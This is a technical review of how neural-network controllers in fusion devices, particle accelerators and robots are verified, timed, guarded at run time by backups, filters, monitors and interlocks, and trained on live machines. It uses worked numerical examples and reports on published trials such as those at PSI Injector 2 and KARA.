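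The eight verifiers gave a correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. In the rest, they ran out of time or memory or could not handle the code. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems that came from networks trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the other seven tools solved none of them. Whole-program proofs are therefore infeasible for most learned controllers, although specialised tools can verify much larger networks if they treat the arithmetic as exact.

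#### A result that changed after conversion

Manino and colleagues also found verification results that no longer held after conversion. They translated networks and properties from the 2022 network verification competition into C, then replayed on the C programs the counterexamples that competing tools had found for 208 of the properties. For two properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. One property concerned a ground robot and had five counterexamples, and the other concerned a standard model of an oscillator and had six.

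The C versions may still violate those two properties for other inputs. Some of the counterexamples may also have been inexact before conversion, since earlier competitions accepted violations within a small tolerance. A proof that no longer holds after conversion is more dangerous. Replaying inputs cannot reveal this, so the team had to trust the original verdicts for properties the tools had reported as proved.

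#### Errors in the verifiers

CBMC solved the most problems correctly, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. Many of its errors came from functions such as the exponential, whose code was not part of the program. When the team supplied that code, the false alarms on those problems almost disappeared. PeSCo gave ten false proofs, 17% of its definite answers. A false proof can put an unsafe controller into service, whereas a false alarm takes up an engineer's time.

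All the study's authors help develop ESBMC. Its 2022 and 2023 versions gave many wrong answers, up to 295, mainly because of a programming mistake in a different part of the tool. Nobody discovered the mistake until the team published an earlier set of test problems. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved more problems but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave none but solved fewer. A verifier's record applies to one version, so engineers should test each new release on problems with known answers.

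Rounding inside a verifier can also cause a false proof. As Szász and colleagues recount, Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a network designed to cause numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use. In the 2025 tests, three of the eight configurations that could process that network still produced a false proof. Also in 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the running network.

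### Timing and tests with the real computer

A proof that assumes a maximum delay in the control loop needs a guarantee that the computer will respond within that delay. A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) argues that networks should be easy to time, because most are fixed mathematical formulas. Its approach converts the network to C, compiles it and uses a timing-analysis tool to calculate the worst-case execution time from the compiled program.

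Fusion experiments usually measure the running time instead. *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs the plasma on TCV and must finish within 100 microseconds. Computing exponentials took about 80% of the running time, and storing them for reuse nearly halved the total. One version then took 78 ± 5 microseconds. The team ran it on a reserved processor core alongside the live control system, so a late answer could do no harm.

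Timing measurements can miss rare delays. At 10,000 calculations a second, a delay that affects one in a million would occur every 100 seconds on average. One late command may not matter, but a proof has to cover the case where it comes at the worst moment.

Conversion can also fail. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) compared eleven fusion networks on control computers. The team did not convert one of them for a widely used Nvidia tool because the version of the tool lacked some operations the network needed. *Implementation of AI/Deep Learning Disruption Predictor into a Plasma Control System* (2022) reports that, at DIII-D, Keras2c converts a network and automatically tests the result. Such tests can catch a misplaced weight or a missing layer, but they cover only the inputs that someone chose.

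In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulator that produces the plant's sensor signals in real time. The test can reveal wrong scaling, swapped signs and late commands before the machine is at risk. In the one-variable loop with two samples of delay, the swings double about every 12 samples, so even a short test would show the problem. None of the studies found so far reports such a test for a network with a closed-loop proof.

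These tests still use a simulated plant, so they cannot detect drift in the real one. An engineer can allow for drift in the proof instead. If the growth factor in the example may be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.3, x stays within ±0.25 instead of ±0.2 under disturbances of up to 0.1. The engineer then has to measure the growth factor from time to time, because the proof no longer applies if it rises above 1.3.

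## What catches a wrong decision while the instrument is running?

A controller keeps sending commands even after the plant has drifted outside the range that a proof assumed. Engineers therefore add run-time assurance, a trusted mechanism that watches the controller and overrides it when needed. In a well-known example from May 2016, the controller was a student pilot, who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An onboard computer then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The computer compared the flight path with a terrain map and used no information about the pilot, so the same design could guard a neural network.

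One small plant is enough to compare the main methods:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with |u| ≤ 0.1 and a hard limit of |x| ≤ 1

A guard has to act at 0.5, although the hard limit is 1. At 0.5, the plant adds 0.1 per step and the strongest opposing command removes 0.1, so x stays where it is. From 0.51, x grows even under the strongest opposing command and passes 1 on the 22nd step. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit anything but is no longer safe.

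### Limits on the command

The simplest guard caps the command, as on EXL-50U, where software keeps the coil voltage within 180 volts. The cap does not depend on the plant's state. In the example, a network that starts at x = 0.4 and commands +0.1 at every step stays within its cap, yet x rises to 0.58, 0.80 and then 1.06.

A rate limit restricts how much the command can change from one step to the next. This reduces wear on actuators and smooths the change when one controller takes over from another, but it can also block an emergency response. Suppose the command can change by at most 0.05 per step, x is 0.4 and the last command was +0.1. Without the rate limit, a command of −0.1 would bring x down to 0.38. With it, the next command can be no lower than +0.05, so x rises to at least 0.53, and no later command can stop the growth. On an unstable plant, engineers should apply the rate limit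 to the network's command but not to the guard's, so that the guard can act immediately.

### Switching to a trusted backup

The Simplex architecture pairs an untrusted, high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor switches between them. In the example, the backup could be u = −0.7x, capped at 0.1, which recovers from any state between −0.5 and 0.5. The monitor has to check both the plant's current state and the state the network's command would produce. At x = 0.45 the backup can still recover, but a command of +0.1 would take x to 0.64, outside that range. A monitor that checked only the current state would have to switch at 0.33, because above that the worst command could take x past 0.5.

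Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on hardware, including a pendulum that a motorised arm must keep balanced upright. A network with 128 neurons was the main controller and a linear controller was the backup. Every two milliseconds, the monitor checked an index, calculated from the pendulum's angles and speeds, that stays below 1 while the backup can recover the pendulum. It switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index had fallen below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum, the network's response drove it towards instability, and the backup recovered it.

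The network ran in an isolated part of the computer with no direct access to the motor. The monitor also checked for late commands, which was important because the network's commands took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period to arrive. The team had little computing time to spare, so they left out the check on where each command would lead. Their index was cautious enough that this never mattered in their experiments, but they acknowledge that a guarantee would require the check.

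Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that check the backup during operation, so it need not be proved safe for every state in advance. Before each step, the guard simulates the backup and accepts the network's command only if a safe recovery would still exist afterwards. If the guard cannot find a new recovery plan, it carries out the last one it found. A guard can also account for disturbances by computing reachable sets during operation, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

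*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that a second network could share the first one's design faults, so the usual remedy is to use a different algorithm or different sensors.

Simplex interrupts the network more than necessary if engineers underestimate what the backup can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by letting the monitor choose among several backups. The monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst case was under a tenth of the robot's control period, but it would be far too slow for the shape controller on DIII-D.

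### Shields from temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe a sequence. For a water bath with an on–off heater and one command a minute, two such rules could be:

- Always, the water is at or below 60 °C.
- Always, if the heater switches on or off, it does not switch again at either of the next two commands.

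The second rule protects the relay. Suppose the heater warms the water by at most 1 °C a minute, and the water never warms while the heater is off. A program can turn these rules into a shield, which blocks any command that could make a later violation unavoidable. The program first marks the states that break a rule. It then marks any state from which every permitted command leads to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The resulting shield blocks any command to switch the heater on above 57 °C, a limit that neither rule states, because the heater would then have to stay on for three minutes.

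Shields suit start-up sequences and other on–off decisions. They are harder to build for a plant with many continuous variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of states to check. Hobbs and colleagues use "shield" more broadly, for any run-time guard that operates during reinforcement learning.

### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter corrects the network's command instead of replacing the controller. If u_net is the network's command, the filter for the example chooses u to

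minimise (u − u_net)²

subject to |u| ≤ 0.1 and |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.5

At x = 0.4, a network command of +0.1 would take x to 0.58. The filter requires 0.48 + u ≤ 0.5, so it cuts the command to 0.02, which takes x to 0.5. A network command of −0.05 already meets both conditions and passes unchanged. For larger plants, Hobbs and colleagues write each safety condition as a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0. Choosing the command is then a quadratic program, which computers can usually solve quickly.

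If the network goes on commanding +0.1, the filter holds x at 0.5 with the full opposing command, and any disturbance in the wrong direction then makes recovery impossible. A barrier function lets the filter act earlier. With B(x) = 0.5 − |x|, the filter can require that

B(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) B(x(t))

for some α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 1 gives the original filter, which starts to trim a command of +0.1 at x = 0.33. With α = 0.5 it starts at 0.21, and at x = 0.4 it changes the command to −0.03. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, developed a filter for industrial systems with one such setting. They note that existing filters based on a set of safe states typically act only at its edge.

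A badly chosen condition can leave the filter with no command that both satisfies the condition and is within the actuator's limits. Suppose an engineer requires only that the next x be at most 1. A network that commands +0.1 from x = 0.4 can then reach x = 1. There the filter would need a command of −0.2, but the actuator can supply only −0.1. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for linear plants that show in advance where such conflicts can occur.

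To keep a filter from returning no answer, engineers often let it violate its safety condition with a penalty. The robot filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) does this. In the example, suppose the filter may let x exceed 0.5 by an amount s if it adds 100s² to the quantity it minimises. At x = 0.4, it now lets x reach 0.5008. No command can stop x from growing from there, even though the excess is only 0.0008. A filter of this kind therefore needs a buffer inside the true boundary.

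Filters can also create behaviour that neither the plant nor the network had before. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) cites work on barrier filters that hold a system at an unwanted resting point or make it oscillate indefinitely. An engineer should therefore test the network and filter together.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The guards above check a command's effect on the plant, while a monitor for unfamiliar inputs checks whether conditions still resemble those in training.

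One method measures how far the current readings are from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance is too large. Suppose two thermometers each read between 20 and 40 °C during training but always agreed to within 0.3 °C. Readings of 25 and 35 °C would pass a range check on each thermometer, but they are far from every pair in the training data. The method can raise unnecessary alarms, because a network may handle some unfamiliar readings well.

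Another method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their commands differ. The commands tend to differ more where training examples were sparse. However, the networks can all produce the same wrong command, particularly if the training data or simulator was wrong.

A monitor can also compare the plant's behaviour with a model's prediction. For the example, this difference, called the residual, is

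x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t) − u(t)

If the growth factor rises to 1.3, the residual is 0.04 at x = 0.4 but only 0.005 at x = 0.05, so a change in the plant can go unnoticed while x stays small. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a learned model of normal motion to monitor humanoid robots 50 times a second.

Each method produces a score, and someone has to decide which score should raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from n scores recorded in normal operation. For a false-alarm probability of at most α, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes number

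k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but new normal scores must arise in the same way as the recorded ones, as with the guarantee from 99 trial runs. It also does not limit how many failures are missed.

A 1% false-alarm limit applies to each check, so at ten checks a second it allows one false alarm every ten seconds on average. To allow only one a month, the engineer would need about 26 million normal scores, which would take a month to record. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) instead limits the probability of any false alarm during a whole run. Its monitor tests whether a learned barrier function still holds. On two simulated systems with valid barriers, the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit.

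Normal conditions also change over time. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) cites adaptive conformal methods, which keep adjusting the threshold. This reduces false alarms from changes such as the seasons, but the threshold may also adapt to a slowly drifting sensor.

### How often monitors are wrong

Run-time monitors can catch the faults that engineers plan for. On the space-debris arm that Farrell and colleagues describe, the monitors detected injected faults. Error rates for real, unplanned failures are harder to find.

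No learned controller runs the beam at SuperKEKB, a Japanese particle collider, but the monitoring problem there is the same. A large part of the beam sometimes disappears within tens of microseconds, and these losses have damaged equipment. The existing sensors mostly react after the loss has begun, and dumping the beam takes another 20–30 microseconds. In *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss*, Haigh, Horak and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs in the beam's sideways motion. They trained one network to predict the position of each bunch of particles and raised an alarm when its prediction errors grew.

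The team replayed recordings of 173 real losses that they had not used for training or calibration. The ranges cover five training runs of the same network.

| Detector | Earlier than a charge-based alarm | At least 28 microseconds earlier | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of recent positions | 86% | 32% | 8 |
| Same, with rescaled signals | 91% | 50% | 12 |
| Simple motion model (Kalman filter) | 75% | 12% | 0 |
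| Prediction network | 86–90% | 29–32% | 1 |
| Faster network, with rescaled signals | 86–91% | 48–52% | 14–22 |

The prediction network gave no early warning in 10–14% of cases, and in roughly 70% it gave less than the 28 microseconds of warning that the team considers enough for a safe dump. A shorter warning could still reduce the damage by allowing an earlier dump, and the existing sensors would act when the network did not. The network's one false alarm may have been a real early sign, because the unusual motion continued for most of the time until the loss.

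These false-alarm counts come from too little data to tell us much about daily operation. Each recording holds only about a millisecond of the data that the networks need, so all 173 together cover less than a fifth of a second. Even with no false alarms, a test that short could not rule out a rate as high as about 17 a second, at 95% confidence. In 2025 and 2026, SuperKEKB had 102 sudden losses in 155 operating days, or about one every 36 hours. For false alarms to be no more common than real losses, the monitor could raise at most one in that time, during which the beam goes round the ring some 13 billion times.

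Haigh and colleagues propose measuring the true rate by running the monitor alongside the machine without letting it dump the beam. They doubt that the current prediction network could keep up with the incoming data.

A monitor's record is harder to interpret once it can act, because its interventions may prevent the failures it predicted. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm is not false just because no failure followed such an intervention. The survey recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the cost of interventions together. A silent trial, in which the monitor cannot intervene, gives clearer figures for the first three.

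### Interlocks and false trips

A filter intercepts every command and needs a model of the plant. An interlock is separate from the controller and usually just compares a few measurements with fixed limits.

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes such a system for a proposed accelerator at CERN. Custom electronics would connect beam-loss monitors, power supplies and other equipment to the system that dumps the beam, and might react within microseconds. Operators could disable certain inputs while the beam was weak, which they need to do when setting up the machine.

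Stopping an instrument can be complicated. At the Large Hadron Collider, the beam and the superconducting magnets both store large amounts of energy. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains that their two protection systems must exchange signals so that the machine can release the energy from both safely.

Using several sensors can reduce false trips. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day and a 1% chance of missing a real danger.

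| Arrangement | False trip | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The acceptable number of false trips depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. If recovering from a trip takes an hour and a missed danger leads to 100 days of repairs, tripping is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds one in 2,400. At SuperKEKB, a false trip means refilling the ring from zero. At LIGO, a bad mirror command usually just breaks the lock. A guard that also broke the lock would do about as much harm as the failure it was meant to prevent, so switching to the old controller would make more sense than shutting down.

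False trips also lead people to disable protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

Software can intervene before the machine's own interlocks have to. In a 2025 hardware trial at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, a reinforcement-learning policy tuned a particle accelerator called Injector 2 under a two-stage guard (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025, *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*). If a phase reading became invalid, beam losses rose too high or the beam current changed by more than 20%, the software returned to the last valid settings, slightly altered. If that failed, it stopped the policy until the current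 had been steady for at least 40 seconds. One 7.8-hour training run produced 51 of these interlocks, only three of them after the policy had settled.

Some laboratories are also developing learned models for protection. *Data-Driven Optimisation of Superconducting Magnets at CEA Paris-Saclay* (2026) describes classifiers that would predict whether an anomaly in a magnet will become a fast or slow quench. If such a classifier could prevent a shutdown, it would need separate evidence that it is reliable, because the protection system would no longer be independent of machine learning.

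### Does a guard make verification unnecessary?

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, shows why an operator might rely on a guard. Users submit their own control programs, and a barrier filter prevents the robots from colliding. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the laboratory treats each one as a black box. Because the filter's guarantee does not depend on how a controller works internally, it still holds after a network is retrained.

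Somebody still has to verify the guard, including its model, code and timing. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that a guard based on an unverified learned certificate, such as a barrier function, offers no guarantee of correctness. It proposes checking the certificate during operation, for the states the system may soon reach.

The plant model must also stay valid. If the example's growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the point of no return moves from 0.5 to 0.4. The filter would still let x reach 0.5, where recovery would be impossible. A disturbance of up to 0.02 per step moves the point by the same amount.

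A faulty sensor can defeat the filter. If the reading sticks at 0.3, every command up to 0.1 appears safe, however large x has become. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals are still arriving and have reasonable values. The F-16 system does not intervene when a supporting system has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

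A guard also needs a safe fallback. It can usually switch off a laser or stop a ground robot, but a plasma carrying a million amperes needs control until the current has ramped down. If the backup controller cannot handle the plasma's present shape, switching to it may cause the disruption the guard was supposed to prevent.

If the model is valid, the sensors work and a safe state is within reach, an engineer does not need to prove that the network itself respects the hard limit, but still needs evidence that it does its job without constant correction. A network that always commands +0.1 keeps the filtered example within its limit, but x stays at 0.5 instead of zero. Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and advise against using it at all where a simple controller would do.

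A filter, like an interlock, does little to protect the measurement. In the example, a network that computes u = −2.2x makes x alternate between 0.04 and −0.04 at every step. The command never exceeds 0.088 and x stays far from 0.5, so the filter never intervenes. If x were the angle of a mirror, this vibration could appear in the data for as long as the network ran. A guard's corrections can also disturb a measurement, so the guard should record when it makes each one.

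## Can a controller learn on a live machine without damaging it?

Several laboratories have let a learning program adjust a real particle beam. At the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland, such programs tripped interlocks dozens of times, but no damage appears in the published accounts. The lack of damage is mostly due to weak beams, narrow ranges of settings and the machine's own protection. The learning methods contributed less, and even one designed for safety tripped an interlock.

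### Why mistakes are expensive

Beam loss occurs when particles stray from their path and hit the machine. They heat what they hit and can damage vacuum parts or make the surrounding material radioactive. They can also quench a superconducting magnet by warming a small part of its coil, which the current then heats further. The warm region spreads until the protection system shuts the magnet down. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) points out that stray particles can also weaken permanent magnets over time at SwissFEL, PSI's X-ray laser.

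Even a small fractional loss matters when the beam is powerful. PSI's proton accelerator produces a beam of 1.42 megawatts, so losing 0.02% of it puts 284 watts into the machine. Loss monitors line the beam's path, and a reading above the limit on any one of them stops the beam.

Free trial and error would also take too long. At Injector 2, the first of PSI's two cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles along a widening spiral), the beam needed about 60 seconds to settle after a change in the main magnet current. Haj Tahar and colleagues cut this to 10 seconds by changing the current by twice the intended amount and then bringing it back to the intended value. At 10 seconds each, a million trial steps would still take 116 days, and the experiments that depend on the beam need that time.

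### Training in a simulator

Engineers can avoid most of the risk by training the policy in simulation and freezing it before running it on the machine, as the LIGO team did. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes several accelerator policies trained this way. For ARES, an electron accelerator in Hamburg, researchers used millions of simulated steps to train policies that focus and steer the beam. They could not measure the incoming beam or the misalignment of the magnets, so they chose random values for both in each training run.

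| Machine | Task | Result on the real machine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES, Germany | Focus and steer the beam | Slightly larger final error than two operators | About ten times faster than the operators |
| CAFe II, China | Correct the beam's path | Typical error below 1 mm | About a tenth of the experts' time |
| COSY, Germany | Shape the beam for injection | Matched operators | Much less time than operators |
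| AWAKE, CERN | Correct the beam's path | Typical error below 2 mm in one or two steps | As good as a policy trained on the machine |

A later study at ARES compared a simulator-trained policy with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the machine's measurements and uses it to choose each new setting. Over 300 simulated trials, the policy's median error was about a tenth of the optimiser's. In 22 trials on the real machine, the policy did better most of the time, but by a smaller margin. This is probably due in part to differences between the simulator and the real machine, which don't affect Bayesian optimisation because it needs no simulator.

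A policy that transfers well may also stop working later. On another task at AWAKE, setting up the electron beam line, trained policies needed only a few steps at first. Weeks or months later they needed more steps or failed, because the relation between the settings and the beam had drifted.

### Learning from a machine's records

Where no good simulator exists, engineers can fit a model to a machine's logs and train the policy on that model. Researchers at Fermilab did this for the magnet regulator of the Booster, a ring that accelerates protons 15 times a second. The regulator uses the magnet current from each cycle to correct the next cycle. Disturbances include changes in air temperature and interference from neighbouring machines, according to *BOOSTR* (2021), which describes a dataset from this system. *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (2022) reports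 that the conventional PID regulator already keeps its error to about 0.1% of the minimum current.

The learned policy roughly halved the regulator's error on the model fitted to the logs. The team also put the network on an FPGA, where it computed a command in a few microseconds, but Anzalone reports that this version ran only on a test bench. The improvement was therefore shown only on the fitted model, not on the Booster. *Fast Adaptive Neural Control of Resonant Extraction at Fermilab* (Whitbeck, Berlioz and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Fermilab project that also optimises its controllers in simulation, with plans to run them on an FPGA.

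Logs mostly record settings that operators considered reasonable, so they contain little about the bad settings that a learning policy may try. A model fitted to such logs can predict held-out records almost perfectly and still be a poor guide for training the policy. Haj Tahar and colleagues' model of Injector 2, fitted to about 63 days of operation, explained 99% of the variation in held-out data. Pretraining on it helped in one configuration. In another, with only two of the four accelerating cavities active, the pretrained policy learned more slowly and less steadily than one that started from random weights. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the model and the machine, although its records included months of operation with just those two types of cavity.

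### Trying only settings that look safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation learns on the machine itself but restricts which settings it may try. Alongside its model of performance, it fits a model to every quantity that has a limit, such as the reading of a loss monitor. A setting x is allowed only if, for every limit,

estimate(x) + uncertainty(x) ≤ limit − margin

Suppose a magnet is set to 0, where the loss is 40% of its limit. With a 10% safety margin, the program may try a new setting only if the estimated loss plus its uncertainty is at most 90% of the limit. At a setting of 1, the model estimates a loss of 50% with an uncertainty of 20%, so the total is 70% and the program may try it. At 2, the estimate is 60% with an uncertainty of 40%, and the total of 100% is too high. Measuring the loss at 1 might reduce the uncertainty at 2 to 20%, which would bring the total there down to 80% and extend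 the range of permitted settings further from the known safe point.

Kirschner and colleagues compared several search methods on PSI's proton accelerator, with 224 monitored signals. In the first experiment they used a weak beam and five deliberately misadjusted magnets. Nelder–Mead, a classical search method, tripped an interlock at step 12, and Bayesian optimisation without the safety rule did so at step 19. The versions of Bayesian optimisation with the rule caused no trips and reduced beam losses about as much as the best unrestricted method.

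The second experiment used 16 magnets at nearly full beam current. A safe variant that adjusted one magnet at a time tripped an interlock and stopped after 110 steps, while another variant finished twice without a trip. The team had set the margin to zero and combined all 224 limits into one by tracking whichever signal was closest to its limit. This combined quantity can change slope abruptly when a different signal becomes the closest, which makes it harder to predict. The team now recommends a larger margin and more cautious models, but the published full-current runs do not test that advice. The guarantee always depends on an assumption about how smoothly the losses vary between measurements.

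Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, took a simpler precaution than modelling the losses at SuperKEKB, the Japanese collider. While the collider was taking data, their program adjusted three settings that control how beam enters the ring. It searched a small region around the current settings, moved the region towards the best result, and changed the magnets in tiny steps.

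The tool ran on 12 days in late 2024 without triggering a beam abort. With so few days, the true rate could still be as high as one abort every four days, at 95% confidence. On six of those days, injection efficiency rose by more than normal fluctuations could explain. On the best-known day it rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed a record beam current and contributed to a record collision rate.

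Both methods find a good setting, but neither learns a policy that reacts to changes. Kato and Mitsuka note that the best settings at SuperKEKB shift within a few hours, so operators have to repeat the search.

### Putting a price on violations

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the goal and the limit apart. Each step has a reward and also a cost, such as the beam loss or a 1 whenever an interlock trips. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, discounted by γ as in ordinary reinforcement learning, subject to the condition that the expected value of

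cost(0) + γ cost(1) + γ² cost(2) + …

is at most a budget d. A common way to solve this is to maximise

total reward − λ (total cost − d)

where λ is the price of a violation. If the policy exceeds its budget during training, the algorithm raises λ, and if it stays below the budget, λ falls. The designer no longer has to guess how many points an interlock trip should cost.

But this condition limits only an average, so a single step can still exceed the trip limit. Suppose the budget allows an average beam loss of 10% of the trip limit. A policy that loses 10% of the limit at every step never trips, but one that loses nothing for 99 steps and then ten times the limit on the hundredth has the same average. If the constraint counts trips instead, a budget of one per hundred steps permits a trip about every 17 minutes at Injector 2's pace. A budget of zero would rule out trips by the finished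 policy, but the algorithm usually learns to avoid violations by committing some. On a real machine, a safety filter or a fixed cap has to enforce the limit at each step.

In a simulation of part of CEBAF, an American electron accelerator, researchers used a learned model to predict when a policy would miss the required beam energy, and penalised those predictions separately from the reward. Anzalone reports that policies trained this way reached the required range in 88 to 100% of trials, compared with at most 50% when the penalty was part of the ordinary reward. The method has not run on the accelerator itself. According to the survey, the accelerator deployments it covers rely on penalties, resets and capped commands, and none has a formal safety guarantee.

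### Learning on the beam

In 2020, Kain and colleagues reported the first such training at CERN, on the AWAKE and LINAC4 beam lines. At AWAKE, a policy with eleven adjustable settings learned to correct the beam's path in about 350 steps, or half an hour. Whenever a command went outside its permitted range, the software ended the attempt and reset the magnets, so the policy learned where the limits were only after crossing them.

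Live training has since worked on other instruments. Anzalone reports that at CRESST, an underground search for dark matter in Italy, policies learned to tune three cryogenic detectors about as quickly and as well as experts. A bad setting there mainly reduces sensitivity, so it is easier to experiment there than on a powerful beam.

#### Thousands of steps in a millisecond

Training data is plentiful at KARA, a storage ring in Karlsruhe, because the beam goes round 2.7 million times a second. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained there to damp the beam's sideways oscillations. The network has 16 hidden neurons. It takes the last eight beam positions as input and sends a signal to an electrode that pushes the beam. The whole loop takes 2.8 microseconds.

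The network runs on a chip that combines an FPGA with a processor and circuits for fast multiplication. Training takes place on an ordinary computer in the control room. After every 2,048 steps, the chip sends its record to this computer, which updates the weights, and the chip loads them for the next attempt. The team started from random weights and used no simulator. They describe the result as comparable to the ring's commercial feedback system, and Anzalone reports that every trained version damped the oscillation faster.

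Scomparin and colleagues limited each training episode to 2,048 steps so that a bad policy would not have time to lose the beam. If the network acts once per turn, that is about three quarters of a millisecond. The short episodes protect the machine during training but could hide a slow instability. An oscillation that grows by 0.01% per turn grows by only 23% in 2,048 turns, but after 100,000 turns, or 37 milliseconds, it is 22,000 times larger. Before such a policy runs continuously, engineers need longer trials with a separate system ready to take over.

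#### Twelve days at Injector 2

The spring 2025 trial at Injector 2 gives the fullest count of interlocks found so far. Most of the team, including the lead author, work for Transmutex, a company developing accelerator-driven reactors. Their policy controlled 14 settings. It trained with a beam of 20 microamperes, a hundredth of the current operators used to set up the machine, so even losing the whole beam would have released only about 1.4 kilowatts.

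The team tested five configurations, which differ in how many turns the beam makes before it leaves the cyclotron.

| Turns | Policy started from | Hours until reliable | Interlocks, policy | Operators' tuning time | Interlocks, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Random weights | 4.0 | 21 | Not given | Not given |
| 73 | Model of past operation | 2.3 | 12 | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 74 | The policy for 73 turns | 5.8 | 51 | 9 minutes | 3 |
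| 89 | Random weights | 0.9 | 0 | 47 minutes | 7 |
| 60 | Random weights | 2.1 | 4 | 10 minutes | 0 |

Operators were faster in all four configurations for which the team reports operator tuning times, and they had also tuned the machine before each training run. The interlock counts are harder to compare because the policy's count includes the team's own software guard. The study's text describes the 89-turn run as trained from random weights, but its table lists it as pretrained.

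The worst result came from reusing the policy for the 73-turn configuration on the 74-turn one. The policy needed nearly six hours to adapt and caused more interlocks than all the other runs in the table combined. Engineers should therefore treat even a small change in the machine as a new training task until tests show otherwise.

The trained policies did better at holding the beam steady. The team froze three of them and left each in control overnight, for about 12 hours, while software occasionally disturbed the settings. None caused an interlock, but a 12-hour run without one rules out only rates above roughly one every four hours. A frozen policy restored the beam in at most five steps at currents up to 800 microamperes, 40 times the training current. The team had to narrow the range of permitted settings and shorten the steps for the higher currents. Some of the random test disturbances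 tripped interlocks before the policy could respond.

### What retraining does to earlier evidence

During one of those nights, with the beam making 74 turns, losses rose slowly. Retraining the network for half an hour the next day brought them back almost to zero. But the retrained network was a new controller, and the 12 quiet hours came from the old one. Fink and colleagues also assume a fully trained network in their review of verification methods, so a proof about one set of weights does not cover the weights that retraining produces.

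| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of an independent interlock | Still valid, but the interlock may have to act more often |
| Proof of a safety filter | Still valid while its plant model holds |
| Proof about the network or the closed loop | Repeat, except for any part that concerns only the physics |
| Checks of rounding and generated code | Repeat with the new weights |
| Worst-case running time | Usually still valid if the network's size and code are unchanged |
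| Hours without a failure | Start again from zero |
| Alarm thresholds for unfamiliar inputs | Recalculate |

A controller that never stops learning cannot build up much evidence that it is safe. If its weights change every hour, each version runs for at most an hour without a failure, which is only enough to rule out failure rates above three an hour. The case for safety then has to rest on the interlock and the filter. For most instruments it makes more sense to train in separate sessions and freeze the policy between them.

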